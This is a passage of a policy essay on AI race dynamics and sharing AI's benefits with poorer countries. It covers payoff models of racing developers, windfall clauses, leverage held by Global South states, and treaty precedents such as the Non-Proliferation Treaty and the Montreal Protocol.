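| Winner keeps everything | 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Winner pays 0.2 to its rival | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Winner pays 0.2 to countries outside the race | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Both teams give up a fifth of what they get | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Winner pays 0.6 to countries outside the race | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 20% |

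A payment from the winner to its rival narrows the gap between winning and losing by lowering the winner's payoff and raising the loser's. A payment to poorer countries only lowers the winner's payoff, so it has to be three times as large to achieve the same safety. A tax that takes the same fraction from both teams has no effect, because safety depends on the ratio of the loser's payoff (L) to the winner's (W), which the tax doesn't change.

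Poorer countries might therefore gain more from a payment between two rich companies than from receiving the same sum themselves. People in Malawi would suffer from a disaster too, and the payment between companies could cut the probability of one by 30 percentage points. Sending the money to Malawi would cut it by only 3 points, though it would also pay for many clinics.

But the two can be combined. If the winner paid 0.2 to its rival and a tax then took a fifth from each of them, poorer countries would receive 0.24 and safety would stay at 0.80. The tax would make the outcome fairer without undoing the safety gained from the payment between rivals. Fairness to poorer countries and safety in the race are therefore largely separate aims, except in schemes that offer states benefits for complying with a treaty, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes.

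If the racing teams were countries, a dividend paid to everyone in the world would go partly to the racing countries. Suppose each had a tenth of the world's people and the winner paid out 0.2. Each would get back 0.02, and safety would rise to 0.55, only slightly higher than if all the money went to people outside the racing countries.

### What later models add

Recent models represent the gap between winning and losing differently. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player who wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one who loses safely gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) calculates how much the winner would have to share.

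Tan's model has two countries that can each deploy a powerful AI now or wait for more safety research. If either country's AI causes a catastrophe, both suffer equally. A country that expects its rival to deploy therefore doesn't escape the risk by waiting, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. This creates what Tan calls a *suicide region*, in which a country deploys its AI even though it expects to lose more than it gains.

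The remedy is to promise the runner-up a share of the prize. The share at which countries stop deploying too early is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

where π is the chance that the AI is safe, D is the damage that a catastrophe does to each country, and I is the cost of deployment. If the expected damage, (1 − π)D, is twice the cost, the runner-up needs 40% of the prize. If it is ten times the cost, the runner-up needs about 48%. The share never exceeds half, because an equal split removes the advantage of being first.

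Under Tan's equations, giving part of the prize to poorer countries would also discourage a rush, but less than giving it to the runner-up. If the winner gives half the prize to poorer countries and the runner-up gets nothing, the AI has to be worth twice as much before a country rushes to deploy it. Countries would still rush if the AI were valuable enough. If the runner-up received that half instead, they would not rush however valuable the AI was.

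The models differ on whether developers need this incentive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are more careful when a disaster would be worse, because each team's choice affects how likely it is. Tan assumes the risk is the same whoever deploys at a given moment. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is high enough, constant racing stops being an equilibrium, and two selfish firms can restrain themselves without sharing anything. When the danger is low, they race. In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Tan's assumption seems too pessimistic for developers who can watch each other and slow down together, but it may fit the last few weeks of a race.

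In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how fast three competing labs would go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule chosen to maximize their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the numbers as illustrations.

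Each lab in the model keeps some value no matter who wins, and the labs compete for a prize equal to the total value they keep. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the labs would take 55 months and the risk would fall to 12%. Splitting the prize equally would have the same effect, since no lab would gain by arriving first. The result would still differ from the common rule because each lab counts only the third of the added danger that falls on itself.

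In Gan's formulas, as in the two-team race, paying a rival improves safety more than paying anyone else the same amount. If the winner gave half the prize to poorer countries, the risk would still be above 53%. If it gave that half to the two losing labs instead, the risk would be about a third. If every lab gave away the same fraction of everything it had, the risk would not change. These percentages depend on invented inputs, but the advantage of paying a rival holds in all three models.

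### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known proposal for sharing AI profits. It proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a firm could earn only through a fundamental breakthrough that transforms the economy. The money is meant to benefit humanity broadly and, in particular, to reduce any harm from the AI that earned it, not to pay rivals. Signing the clause today costs little, because most firms don't expect ever to make such profits.

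The windfall clause was mainly about fairness. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists it among ways to stop the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening and to help people who lose their jobs to automation. The Windfall Trust, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention, has a similar purpose. Tan uses the term "windfall clause" for payments to the runner-up, but that is a different policy, because a company could honour O'Keefe's clause without paying its rivals anything.

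Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether the original version could also make the race safer. They added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model and let firms place some value on the causes that receive the donations. A firm that cares about malaria gets some satisfaction if a rival wins and the rival's profits pay for bed nets, so winning matters less to it.

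In their standard case, two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and know each other's capabilities. Without the clause, their formula gives a 23% chance of disaster. If the winner has to donate its whole windfall, neither firm has a reason to cut corners and the chance falls to zero. Both firms prefer this arrangement as long as they value donated money at least about 60% as much as money they keep. In more dangerous races, they would accept it even if they valued donations less, because they would gain more from avoiding a disaster.

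If firms place no value on the donations, the clause works like the tax in the two-team race and has no effect on safety. With Bova and colleagues' payoffs in that race, a pledge of a fifth would raise safety from 0.50 to about 0.63 if firms valued the donations as much as their own profit. So pledging money to poorer countries can make an AI company more careful, but only if the company and its rivals care about the people who receive it. Some employees may well value a clinic in Malawi more than half as much as a bonus, but most investors probably don't, and a fund for cancer research might appeal to them more.

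In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks (2023) warns that the clause could make matters worse. Many people who work for a losing company own shares in the winner through their pension funds, so they already have a stake in its success. A donation from the winner's profits would shrink that stake, while the winner's chief executive might gain a huge sum to spend on favourite causes. If the executive valued running the fund as much as profit, W would stay at 1 while L fell from 0.2 to 0.16, and safety would drop to 0.48. An independent trust could prevent this if the executive had no say over its spending or its trustees.

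### Why promises may not be believed

No leading developer seems to have signed a windfall clause in the strict sense. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped what investors could earn and assigned any profit above the cap to its nonprofit parent, whose mission is to benefit humanity. In 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company. The nonprofit's stake could still do a great deal of good, but a competitor deciding how fast to develop AI would be unwise to rely on a promise that the developer can renegotiate when keeping it becomes expensive.

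On September 29, 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits, not to sharing the gains. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord may reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but it won't slow the race because winning is still worth just as much.

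A promise to share the gains affects safety only if rivals believe it while they are still racing. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to leave a windfall clause during the race, since the race would be more dangerous without it. But once a firm has won, keeping the promise costs it a fortune and no longer improves safety. Bova and colleagues recognize that by then the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

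The law may not help much even before then. *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, part of a series on the clause in seven common-law jurisdictions, argues that a court would have no satisfactory remedy if a developer broke its contract. One suggestion is to turn the promise into a tradable security, so that investors have a financial reason to sue, but this would still work only if the winning developer obeyed the court.

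The problem is harder between countries. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) objects that windfall clauses need an outside authority that can enforce them, and that no such authority exists worldwide. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would help labs share computing power and data, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the fees on alignment research. Labs would pay because finding a partner and negotiating on their own would cost more. However, cooperation would also speed the labs up, and Kapelko concedes that the scheme could backfire if the research it funded made AI more capable as well as safer.

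Sharing before anyone has won might be more reliable. Rival companies could buy large stakes in each other, so that the loser would own part of the winner without having to trust it. Google already owns part of Anthropic, which competes with it. Developers could also deposit money with an independent custodian before they deploy a system, as Tan suggests for penalties on unsafe deployment. Neither method would stop a government from seizing the winning company, and competition authorities might reasonably see rivals that share profits and slow down together as a cartel.

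### Motives that money doesn't reach

Developers also race for reasons that transferring money cannot remove. OpenAI said in its charter that it worried about a race late in AI development without time for adequate safety precautions. Yet *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) observes that companies like OpenAI have a strong incentive to beat their competitors. Scientists want to be first, and governments fear that whoever gets the most powerful AI will dominate everyone else.

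Suppose the winner of the two-team race also gained glory or military power worth 0.5, which it couldn't hand over. Safety would start at 0.46, and a payment of 0.2 to the rival would raise it only to 0.58 instead of 0.80. If governments care much more about power than about money, the improvement would be smaller still.

Some developers race because they think they are more careful than their rivals. Tan gives the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples. A developer might believe that its own AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% chance, so it thinks deploying first cuts the danger by 20 percentage points. If a catastrophe would be five times as bad as the prize is good, that reduction is worth as much to the developer as the whole prize, and it would still be a reason to race if the two sides split the prize equally. If both developers think this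 way, each will rush to deploy before the other. Letting them inspect each other's safety work might help more than any payment.

Another danger of sharing the technology itself is that it might create new competitors. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A government might join the race if it received enough computing power and expertise to train frontier models, but a Kenyan clinic that uses a company's model over the internet doesn't, and neither does a farmer with a small model on a phone. Using AI to give poor people medicine and teaching is therefore safer in this respect than giving their governments a frontier lab, although the governments may want the lab more.

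Open publication could in principle have the opposite effect. In Gan's model, if every lab published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, so much of the race would remain. Publishing also helps foreign rivals, an effect Gan's model leaves out.

Finally, investors who expect to keep less of the profit may invest less. This might help safety, since slower progress leaves more time for research. But if only one company promised to share, its investors could move to a competitor that hadn't, making that competitor more likely to win. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues propose a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed. Restricting the clause to extreme profits also puts off fewer investors, because those who think such profits unlikely lose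 little by agreeing to give them away.

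## Can poorer countries affect AI safety, and would a share of the benefits secure their cooperation?

In the models of AI races, paying countries outside the race does little to make it safer, but those models leave out what the countries could do themselves, such as inspecting a data centre or refusing to sign a treaty. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have more influence than most people imagine over whether AI causes a global catastrophe. A developer might train a dangerous system in one of these countries, hire people there to refine it, or build it there by modifying a model someone else released. Governments there could also strengthen or weaken international rules.

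If so, the United States and China have a selfish reason to share AI's benefits, because they may need other countries' help. How much they would share in return depends on what those countries can withhold. Singapore, which supplies several of the paper's best examples, belongs to the Global South politically but is one of the world's richest countries, so we can infer little from its strengths about those of a poor country like Malawi.

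### What poorer countries can withhold

A government can inspect, tax or close a data centre on its own territory. When Abungu and colleagues wrote, 10 megawatts seemed enough for a site to train the most capable models, and they thought many sites in the Global South had that much. They wanted host countries to make operators report large training runs, fine those that failed to, and send inspectors at random. Developers now build training sites of several hundred megawatts or more, mostly in the United States, so the smaller sites matter little for training the most capable models. India may become an important host, since Amazon and Microsoft have each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there. A host country has the most leverage once a company has paid for a building that it cannot move. But countries compete for data centres with cheap land and tax breaks, and a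 country that used its leverage harshly would struggle to attract more of them.

Minerals can give a country strong bargaining power. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths and won concessions from the United States. But China refines most of the world's rare earths, while a country that only mines an ore usually needs others to process it. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt and pushed up the price in 2025 by halting exports. However, cobalt goes mainly into batteries, and manufacturers can make many batteries without it. Neither government was asking for safer AI, and a mining country that did would have to give up revenue for a benefit that the whole world shared.

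Abungu and colleagues also see leverage in data labelling. They want countries such as Kenya to raise labellers' minimum wage, require mental health support and perhaps tax the industry, which would make highly capable AI more expensive to build. The effect would probably be small. Suppose a developer employs 10,000 labellers for 250 days at $15 a day, about what Sama reportedly paid in Kenya. Their wages would total $37.5 million, so doubling them would add less than 4% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. Higher costs might even make AI less safe, because a company might pay for fewer safety ratings rather than give up the model. Abungu and colleagues assume that companies wouldn't want to release a badly misaligned model, but they acknowledge that the richest companies might just pay the higher costs.

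India has a lot of data and many programmers. Abungu and colleagues report that Indian developers contributed 24% of AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, compared with 14% from the United States. But a government cannot easily withhold the labor of programmers who work remotely or emigrate. Laws that keep citizens' data in the country might force companies to train some models there. However, companies already hold enormous collections of text and increasingly generate their own, so India could more easily make a company's products worse for Indians than stop the company from building a powerful model.

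#### Open models

A developer that releases a model openly loses control over what people do with it. Anyone with modest equipment can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on new examples. In 2023 a team made a chatbot called Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's model LLaMA on 70,000 of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The team used GPT-4 to grade the answers, and Vicuna scored 92% as high as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that such imitations had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and much less of its knowledge. A later imitation, Orca, did better after training on detailed explanations as well as answers.

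Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Abungu and colleagues therefore want countries with strong programmers to require risk assessments from anyone who fine-tunes the most advanced open models, and to make developers seek approval before releasing a version that looks dangerous. This technical lever has lost the least importance since 2023, because capable open models are now available almost everywhere and modifying one doesn't require a giant data centre.

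It is also among the hardest for a government to use. Abungu and colleagues reply that India and Singapore run effective tax authorities, so they can regulate well when they care enough. But tax inspectors can follow money through banks, whereas a student who modifies a free model on a rented server is much harder to trace.

#### Markets and votes

A country with many customers can set conditions for selling to them. India has one of the largest groups of ChatGPT users in the world, so an AI company would be reluctant to leave over Indian safety tests. It would be much less reluctant to leave Malawi. But even India has less influence than its number of users suggests, because most of them pay little or nothing. Conditions of sale also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, which may be the first ones people lose control of.

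Malawi has as many votes in the UN General Assembly as the United States. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Poorer countries thus helped create the panel despite US opposition, but neither the panel nor the Assembly can order an AI company to do anything.

Abungu and colleagues give examples of poorer countries winning more than that. In the 1990s, a World Trade Organization agreement required members to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. As HIV spread, African countries and allies such as Brazil and India insisted that public health mattered more. In 2001 the organization's members confirmed that a government could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2003 they let countries without drug factories import copies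 made under such licenses. These decisions were valuable because Indian manufacturers already knew how to make the drugs, and patents were the obstacle. A similar declaration about AI would not give an Indian company the computing power to copy a frontier model.

Poorer countries can also use their influence to weaken rules. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, India argued that developing countries needed room to grow and that rich ones should make the deepest cuts. The agreement says developed countries should cut emissions across their whole economies, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts. Abungu and colleagues fear that developing countries could similarly come to see highly capable AI as essential for development, and support looser rules so that it arrives sooner. Promising them a share of the proceeds might strengthen that belief. Unlike a fixed payment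 for enforcing safety rules, a share that grew with the profits of frontier AI would give them a reason to oppose a pause.

### Would a few countries decide anyway?

If the dangerous decisions all happen in a few American and Chinese companies, most of these ways to influence safety hardly matter. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* describes the argument for starting with a small group of countries, then argues against it. According to that argument, small groups of similar countries agree more quickly, and the countries that host leading AI companies produce most of the risk, so they could remove much of it by agreeing among themselves. Others can join later, as more than 130 countries did with a minimum corporate tax that began in talks among a smaller group.

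Adan replies that AI capabilities spread, and that a single careless country could then endanger everyone, for example by letting somebody publish a tool that helps people design biological weapons. She also thinks that countries left out at the beginning may refuse to join later, as her examples of two failed agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, are meant to show. These examples are imperfect because opposition within Europe was a major reason both failed, but her argument about a careless country doesn't depend on them.

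The more countries are able to produce a dangerous AI system, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to stop somebody from doing so. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance of at least one failure that year is about 3% with three such countries and about 63% with 100. The number of countries is probably still close to three for frontier systems that might escape their makers' control, so agreement between the United States and China would achieve far more than anything India could do. The number is already larger for misuse, because a criminal may not need the most capable model. It will also grow for today's frontier capabilities as they become cheaper.

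This gives poorer countries a real part in keeping the world safe later, but only if the first few companies avoid a catastrophe before then. Paying Kenya to promise not to train a frontier model would achieve little at present, while paying for help in catching people who use AI to design weapons could be valuable now.

### Bargaining power after AI replaces workers

Poorer countries may have only a limited time in which to bargain. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare advanced AI with oil. A government funded by oil doesn't need healthy, educated taxpayers, and it often neglects its people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to have less reason to invest in people or listen to them when AI can do the work instead.

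*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. If AI replaces workers and soldiers one role at a time, each replacement may look sensible to the company or ministry that makes it, but the people replaced lose some of their power to object to the next one.

Both works are mainly about people's influence over their own societies, but similar reasoning applies between countries. A rich country whose companies rely on Filipino call centres has a reason to stay on good terms with the Philippines, and that reason would weaken if AI answered the calls. Poorer countries would still have their land, minerals and votes in international bodies, and they could still cause trouble, for instance by sheltering people who misuse AI. The ability to cause trouble could give them more bargaining power as AI improves, but richer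 countries may respond with threats instead of money.

A poorer country would therefore do better to bargain early and ask for something that doesn't depend on later goodwill. Shares in AI companies would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, although a government could still confiscate them. The payments might also bring the resource curse. A ruler who received a large AI dividend from abroad would need his own taxpayers less, just as he would if his country had found oil. Paying citizens directly would reduce that danger, but the ruler would have to allow it.

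### The proposed exchange

In the simplest version of the exchange, a country accepts safety rules and inspections in return for benefits from the countries and companies that lead in AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. It also identifies three motives for sharing: helping poorer countries grow faster, enabling them to develop and regulate technology for themselves, and advancing leading states' own interests, which may include safety.

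These motives can conflict. An arrangement that makes Kenya depend on American AI may be a success to an American official but would be a failure to a Kenyan who wanted technological independence. The table compares how easily a provider could withdraw different benefits from a country that broke its promises.

| What the country receives | Can the provider withdraw it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
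| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, immediately | Hospitals and offices come to depend on a foreign supplier |
| Use of computers in a foreign data centre | Yes, and the provider can also check for large training runs | Local researchers lose their work if relations sour |
| AI chips | Only future deliveries | The country can train risky models of its own |
| A downloadable model | No | Anyone can remove its safeguards |
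| Money | Only future payments | Officials may steal or waste it |

Benefits that a provider can easily withdraw are the most useful for enforcing safety rules, but they also leave the recipient country the least independent. The provider might also withdraw them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which had planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than if nobody had promised it anything.

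#### Why a generous offer may change nothing

A benefit gives a country a reason to accept safety rules only if the country would otherwise go without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agreement would bring a country AI tools worth $10 million a year, but it could get tools worth $8 million a year on the open market. Joining gains it only $2 million a year, so if following the rules costs it $3 million a year, it will stay out.

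Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model, at $18 a month, would cost about 9% of average income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Subsidized access would have been worth a lot at those prices, but prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast. Lower prices would benefit poorer countries, but would also leave a treaty with less to offer them in return for cooperation.

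Bargaining with these benefits is also morally difficult. If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology, rich countries already owe poorer ones some of what they would be offering. Refusing to let Malawian nurses use a medical AI model until their government signed a treaty would punish patients who have no say over AI policy. Negotiators could avoid this by providing basic services unconditionally and bargaining only over extras, such as computing power for a national research programme. But these extras matter more to officials and researchers than to farmers, so the benefits offered in exchange for cooperation on safety may help the poor least.

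Some sharing doesn't need a bargain. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data that help prevent satellite collisions, because debris from a crash endangers American satellites too. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI for cyber-defence and for detecting epidemics for the same reason. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis think defensive tools carry fewer risks than some other things countries might share.

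#### Who would run it, and what members would give up

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes a *Frontier AI Collaborative* that would obtain or develop AI systems for people whom the market serves badly. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, and work with AI companies, local businesses and governments to adapt the systems. A body like this could spread benefits while asking little of its members. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, that could train frontier models jointly. Keeping a large part of frontier development in one institution might make it easier to secure. The MAGIC proposal goes furthest, since it would forbid everyone else to train such models.

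How much a country gives up under such a treaty depends on where the ban begins. Most proposals limit the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists several of these limits. India's supercomputer AIRAWAT, which ranked 75th in the world in 2023, can perform at most about 410 million billion AI calculations a second. The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit at that speed. In practice it would probably take two or three times as long.

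| Calculations used in training | What happens above this level | Time AIRAWAT would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation begins, under one proposed treaty | 41 minutes |
| 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train the model, under another | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | Only MAGIC may train the model | 4 weeks |
| 10²⁵ | EU law treats the model as a possible systemic risk | 9 months |
| 10²⁶ | The Biden administration required a report, under an order since revoked | Nearly 8 years |

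A ban starting at 10²⁶ calculations would restrict India very little for now, so India would need little compensation. A ban starting at 10²⁴ would prevent it from running a computation that a government computer could finish within months. The lower limit might be safer, but it would affect many more countries, and each could ask for compensation.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares benefit sharing with the Nagoya Protocol, under which, roughly, countries receive payment for genetic resources such as medicinal plants. A company that pays for a plant knows what it is getting. But in an AI treaty, most poorer countries would be offering restraint in a field where they have done little so far, and those sharing the benefits may doubt that they need to give anything in return.

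#### Rival suppliers

Competition between the United States and China helps poorer countries get better offers but makes safety conditions harder to impose. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that this rivalry strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. China's Global AI Governance Initiative names shared benefits as a basic principle, and American officials have promoted AI exports as a way to limit China's influence. If the United States offered access only to countries that accepted strict inspections, a government that disliked the inspections could download a Chinese model. The exchange would therefore work best if the United States and China first agreed on the conditions, so its success depends on the same few countries that could already reduce most of the immediate risk.

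### What earlier bargains achieved

#### Nuclear technology

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the closest precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits countries with the technology to help. The five recognized nuclear powers also promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Almost every country has joined, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

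Critics think civilian nuclear aid was itself dangerous. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, although India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of aid that seems innocent, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the International Atomic Energy Agency's aid programme, the most widely available source of help. It found more weapons activity among countries that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel.

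Aid may not have caused all of this, since governments that already wanted a bomb had an extra reason to ask for reactors. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often have hampered developing countries' ability to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states largely to policies adopted by people who feared that reactors would spread weapons, so their prediction may have failed partly because governments acted on it.

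These findings conflict less than they seem to. If aid doubled a country's chance of seeking a bomb from 2% to 4%, it would be dangerous even though 96% of recipients never sought one. The evidence on the fuel cycle is the most instructive for AI, and is another reason to share medical chatbots rather than the means to train frontier models. But compliance would be harder to check than it is for nuclear material, because inspectors can weigh uranium, while somebody can copy a model without anything going missing. Inspectors would probably do better to count AI chips, which are physical and come from a few manufacturers.

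The treaty's unequal bargain has also caused resentment. More than fifty years later, the nuclear powers still have their weapons, and Abungu and colleagues report that countries in the Non-Aligned Movement have used the treaty's review conferences to object to its inequalities. An AI treaty that stopped everyone else from training powerful models while American and Chinese companies continued would invite the same complaint. MAGIC avoids this in principle, because its moratorium would apply to the leading developers too.

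#### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. India and China stayed out at first because hundreds of millions of their people had yet to buy a refrigerator. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing ones the incremental costs of complying. If a factory needs new equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, the fund pays the extra cost. Its first budget was $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if India and China joined, and both did.

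Besides the fund, the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten more years than rich ones to comply, and its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. Rich countries have since paid in more than $4 billion, every country has joined, and the world has almost stopped producing CFCs. When emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions later fell.

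A few large companies dominated CFC production, as they do AI, and the harm crossed every border. Access to chip exports could also give countries a reason to join an AI agreement, as access to trade in CFCs did for the Montreal Protocol. The greatest difference is that manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, so India could have its refrigerators without damaging the ozone layer. Small AI might be a comparable substitute for a country that wants better clinics and schools, but it would not satisfy a government that wants the military power of a frontier model. Violations would also be harder to detect, because a secret training run, unlike CFC emissions, leaves no trace in the air.

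Paying incremental costs may be the most useful idea to copy. An AI fund could pay a country's extra costs of following safety rules, such as hiring inspectors or testing models in local languages. This would be far cheaper than compensating the country for all the wealth it hoped to get from advanced AI, and the country would have to spend the money on safety.

#### Viruses and vaccines

Poorer countries have had more bargaining power in negotiations over disease, because new viruses often appear there first. In 2007 Indonesia was withholding samples of H5N1 bird flu from the World Health Organization. It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians feared they could not afford. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, which set terms for sharing flu viruses. Vaccine makers that use the samples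 help pay for the surveillance network and agree in advance to supply the World Health Organization during a flu pandemic.

The framework covered only influenza, so it gave nobody a claim to the new COVID-19 vaccines. COVAX, a scheme for distributing them fairly, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered less than half of that, partly because rich countries had already bought most of the early supply. South African scientists helped everyone by reporting the Omicron variant that November, but their country suffered for it when other governments banned flights from southern Africa.

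In May 2025, the World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement. It sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the organization during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. But the members left the rules for exchanging samples and benefits to a later annex, and the agreement could not come into force without it.

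Information about AI failures could become as valuable as virus samples. Kenyan nurses may be the first to notice that a model gives dangerous advice in Swahili, and a bank in Nigeria may be the first victim of a new kind of attack. Their governments would be more willing to report such problems if they expected a quick fix rather than the loss of their access to AI. As with vaccines, rich and poor countries may also want the same scarce supply of frontier AI at the same moment. If a cyberattack made everyone need a defensive model at once, companies would run short of computing power and would probably serve the highest-paying customers first. A poorer country would need the developer to guarantee it a certain quantity before the emergency.

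### What governments have sought and obtained

Governments of poorer countries have so far gained places in discussions and many promises. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments to share usage data and develop multilingual tests. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called there for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. That is less than 50 cents per person in low- and middle-income countries. By the World Bank's forecast, five American companies will spend $3 billion on AI infrastructure about every day and a half in 2026. Still, the fund could pay for many inspectors and language tests if governments or companies provided the money.

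The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state, unlike the early talks among rich countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest that it could host negotiations on benefit sharing, but the UN set it up for discussion, and it has no power to impose safety rules. In July 2025, China proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and warned that a few countries and companies might otherwise monopolize AI. The proposal may appeal to governments that want the technology more than limits on it.

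In September 2026 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a declaration in New Delhi. According to an opinion article in the South African publication ITWeb, they called for wider access to AI resources, stronger safeguards and a larger role for other countries in governing AI. The article says they also warned of security threats, cybercrime, misinformation and deepfakes. Most of these concern how people use AI rather than whether its makers can control it.

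Pledges of money are smaller and less certain than the declarations suggest. In 2024 the American government announced a partnership that pledged $100 million to expand access to AI and build skills in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues are sceptical of such promises in general, because rich countries have a poor record of keeping them. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's longstanding target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid. Rich countries have paid reliably into the Multilateral Fund, but there they had a specific treaty to protect and could see what their money would achieve.

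Binding duties are rarer still. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty open to countries outside Europe, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it doesn't offer members technology or money in return for limits on frontier AI. No poorer country seems to have received either in exchange for a binding promise about frontier systems, so the proposed bargain remains untested. Rich countries have failed to honour looser pledges, but that doesn't show that a well-designed treaty would fail too.

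At the BRICS summit, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, made the proposal with the clearest bearing on control. He asked the group to create an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. Evaluators from poorer countries could test models in languages and conditions that American companies neglect, and their governments would no longer have to rely on developers' claims about safety. The evaluators would need access to the most capable systems, which American companies have no obligation to give them. But China belongs to BRICS, so they could begin with Chinese models, several of which anyone can already download and test. It would be harder to get Chinese companies to submit their strongest models before release, and to wait if the evaluators found something wrong.

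## How do AI risk assessments treat global inequality?

An international body that evaluated AI, as Ramaphosa proposes, would have to decide whether a wider gap between rich and poor countries is one of the dangers to look for. AI risk assessments differ quite a bit on this, partly because inequality can matter to an assessment in three ways.

### Harm, multiplier or cause

Suppose AI takes over most of the office work that companies in rich countries now send to the Philippines. If Filipinos' incomes fell while the owners of the AI grew richer, many people would count the wider gap as a harm in itself.

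The lost income would also make other harms worse. The Philippine government would collect less tax and run fewer laboratories and hospitals, so if somebody used AI to design a dangerous virus, more Filipinos would die of it.

Global inequality might cause new dangers. Young people without jobs might join criminal gangs, and a government that felt cheated might refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

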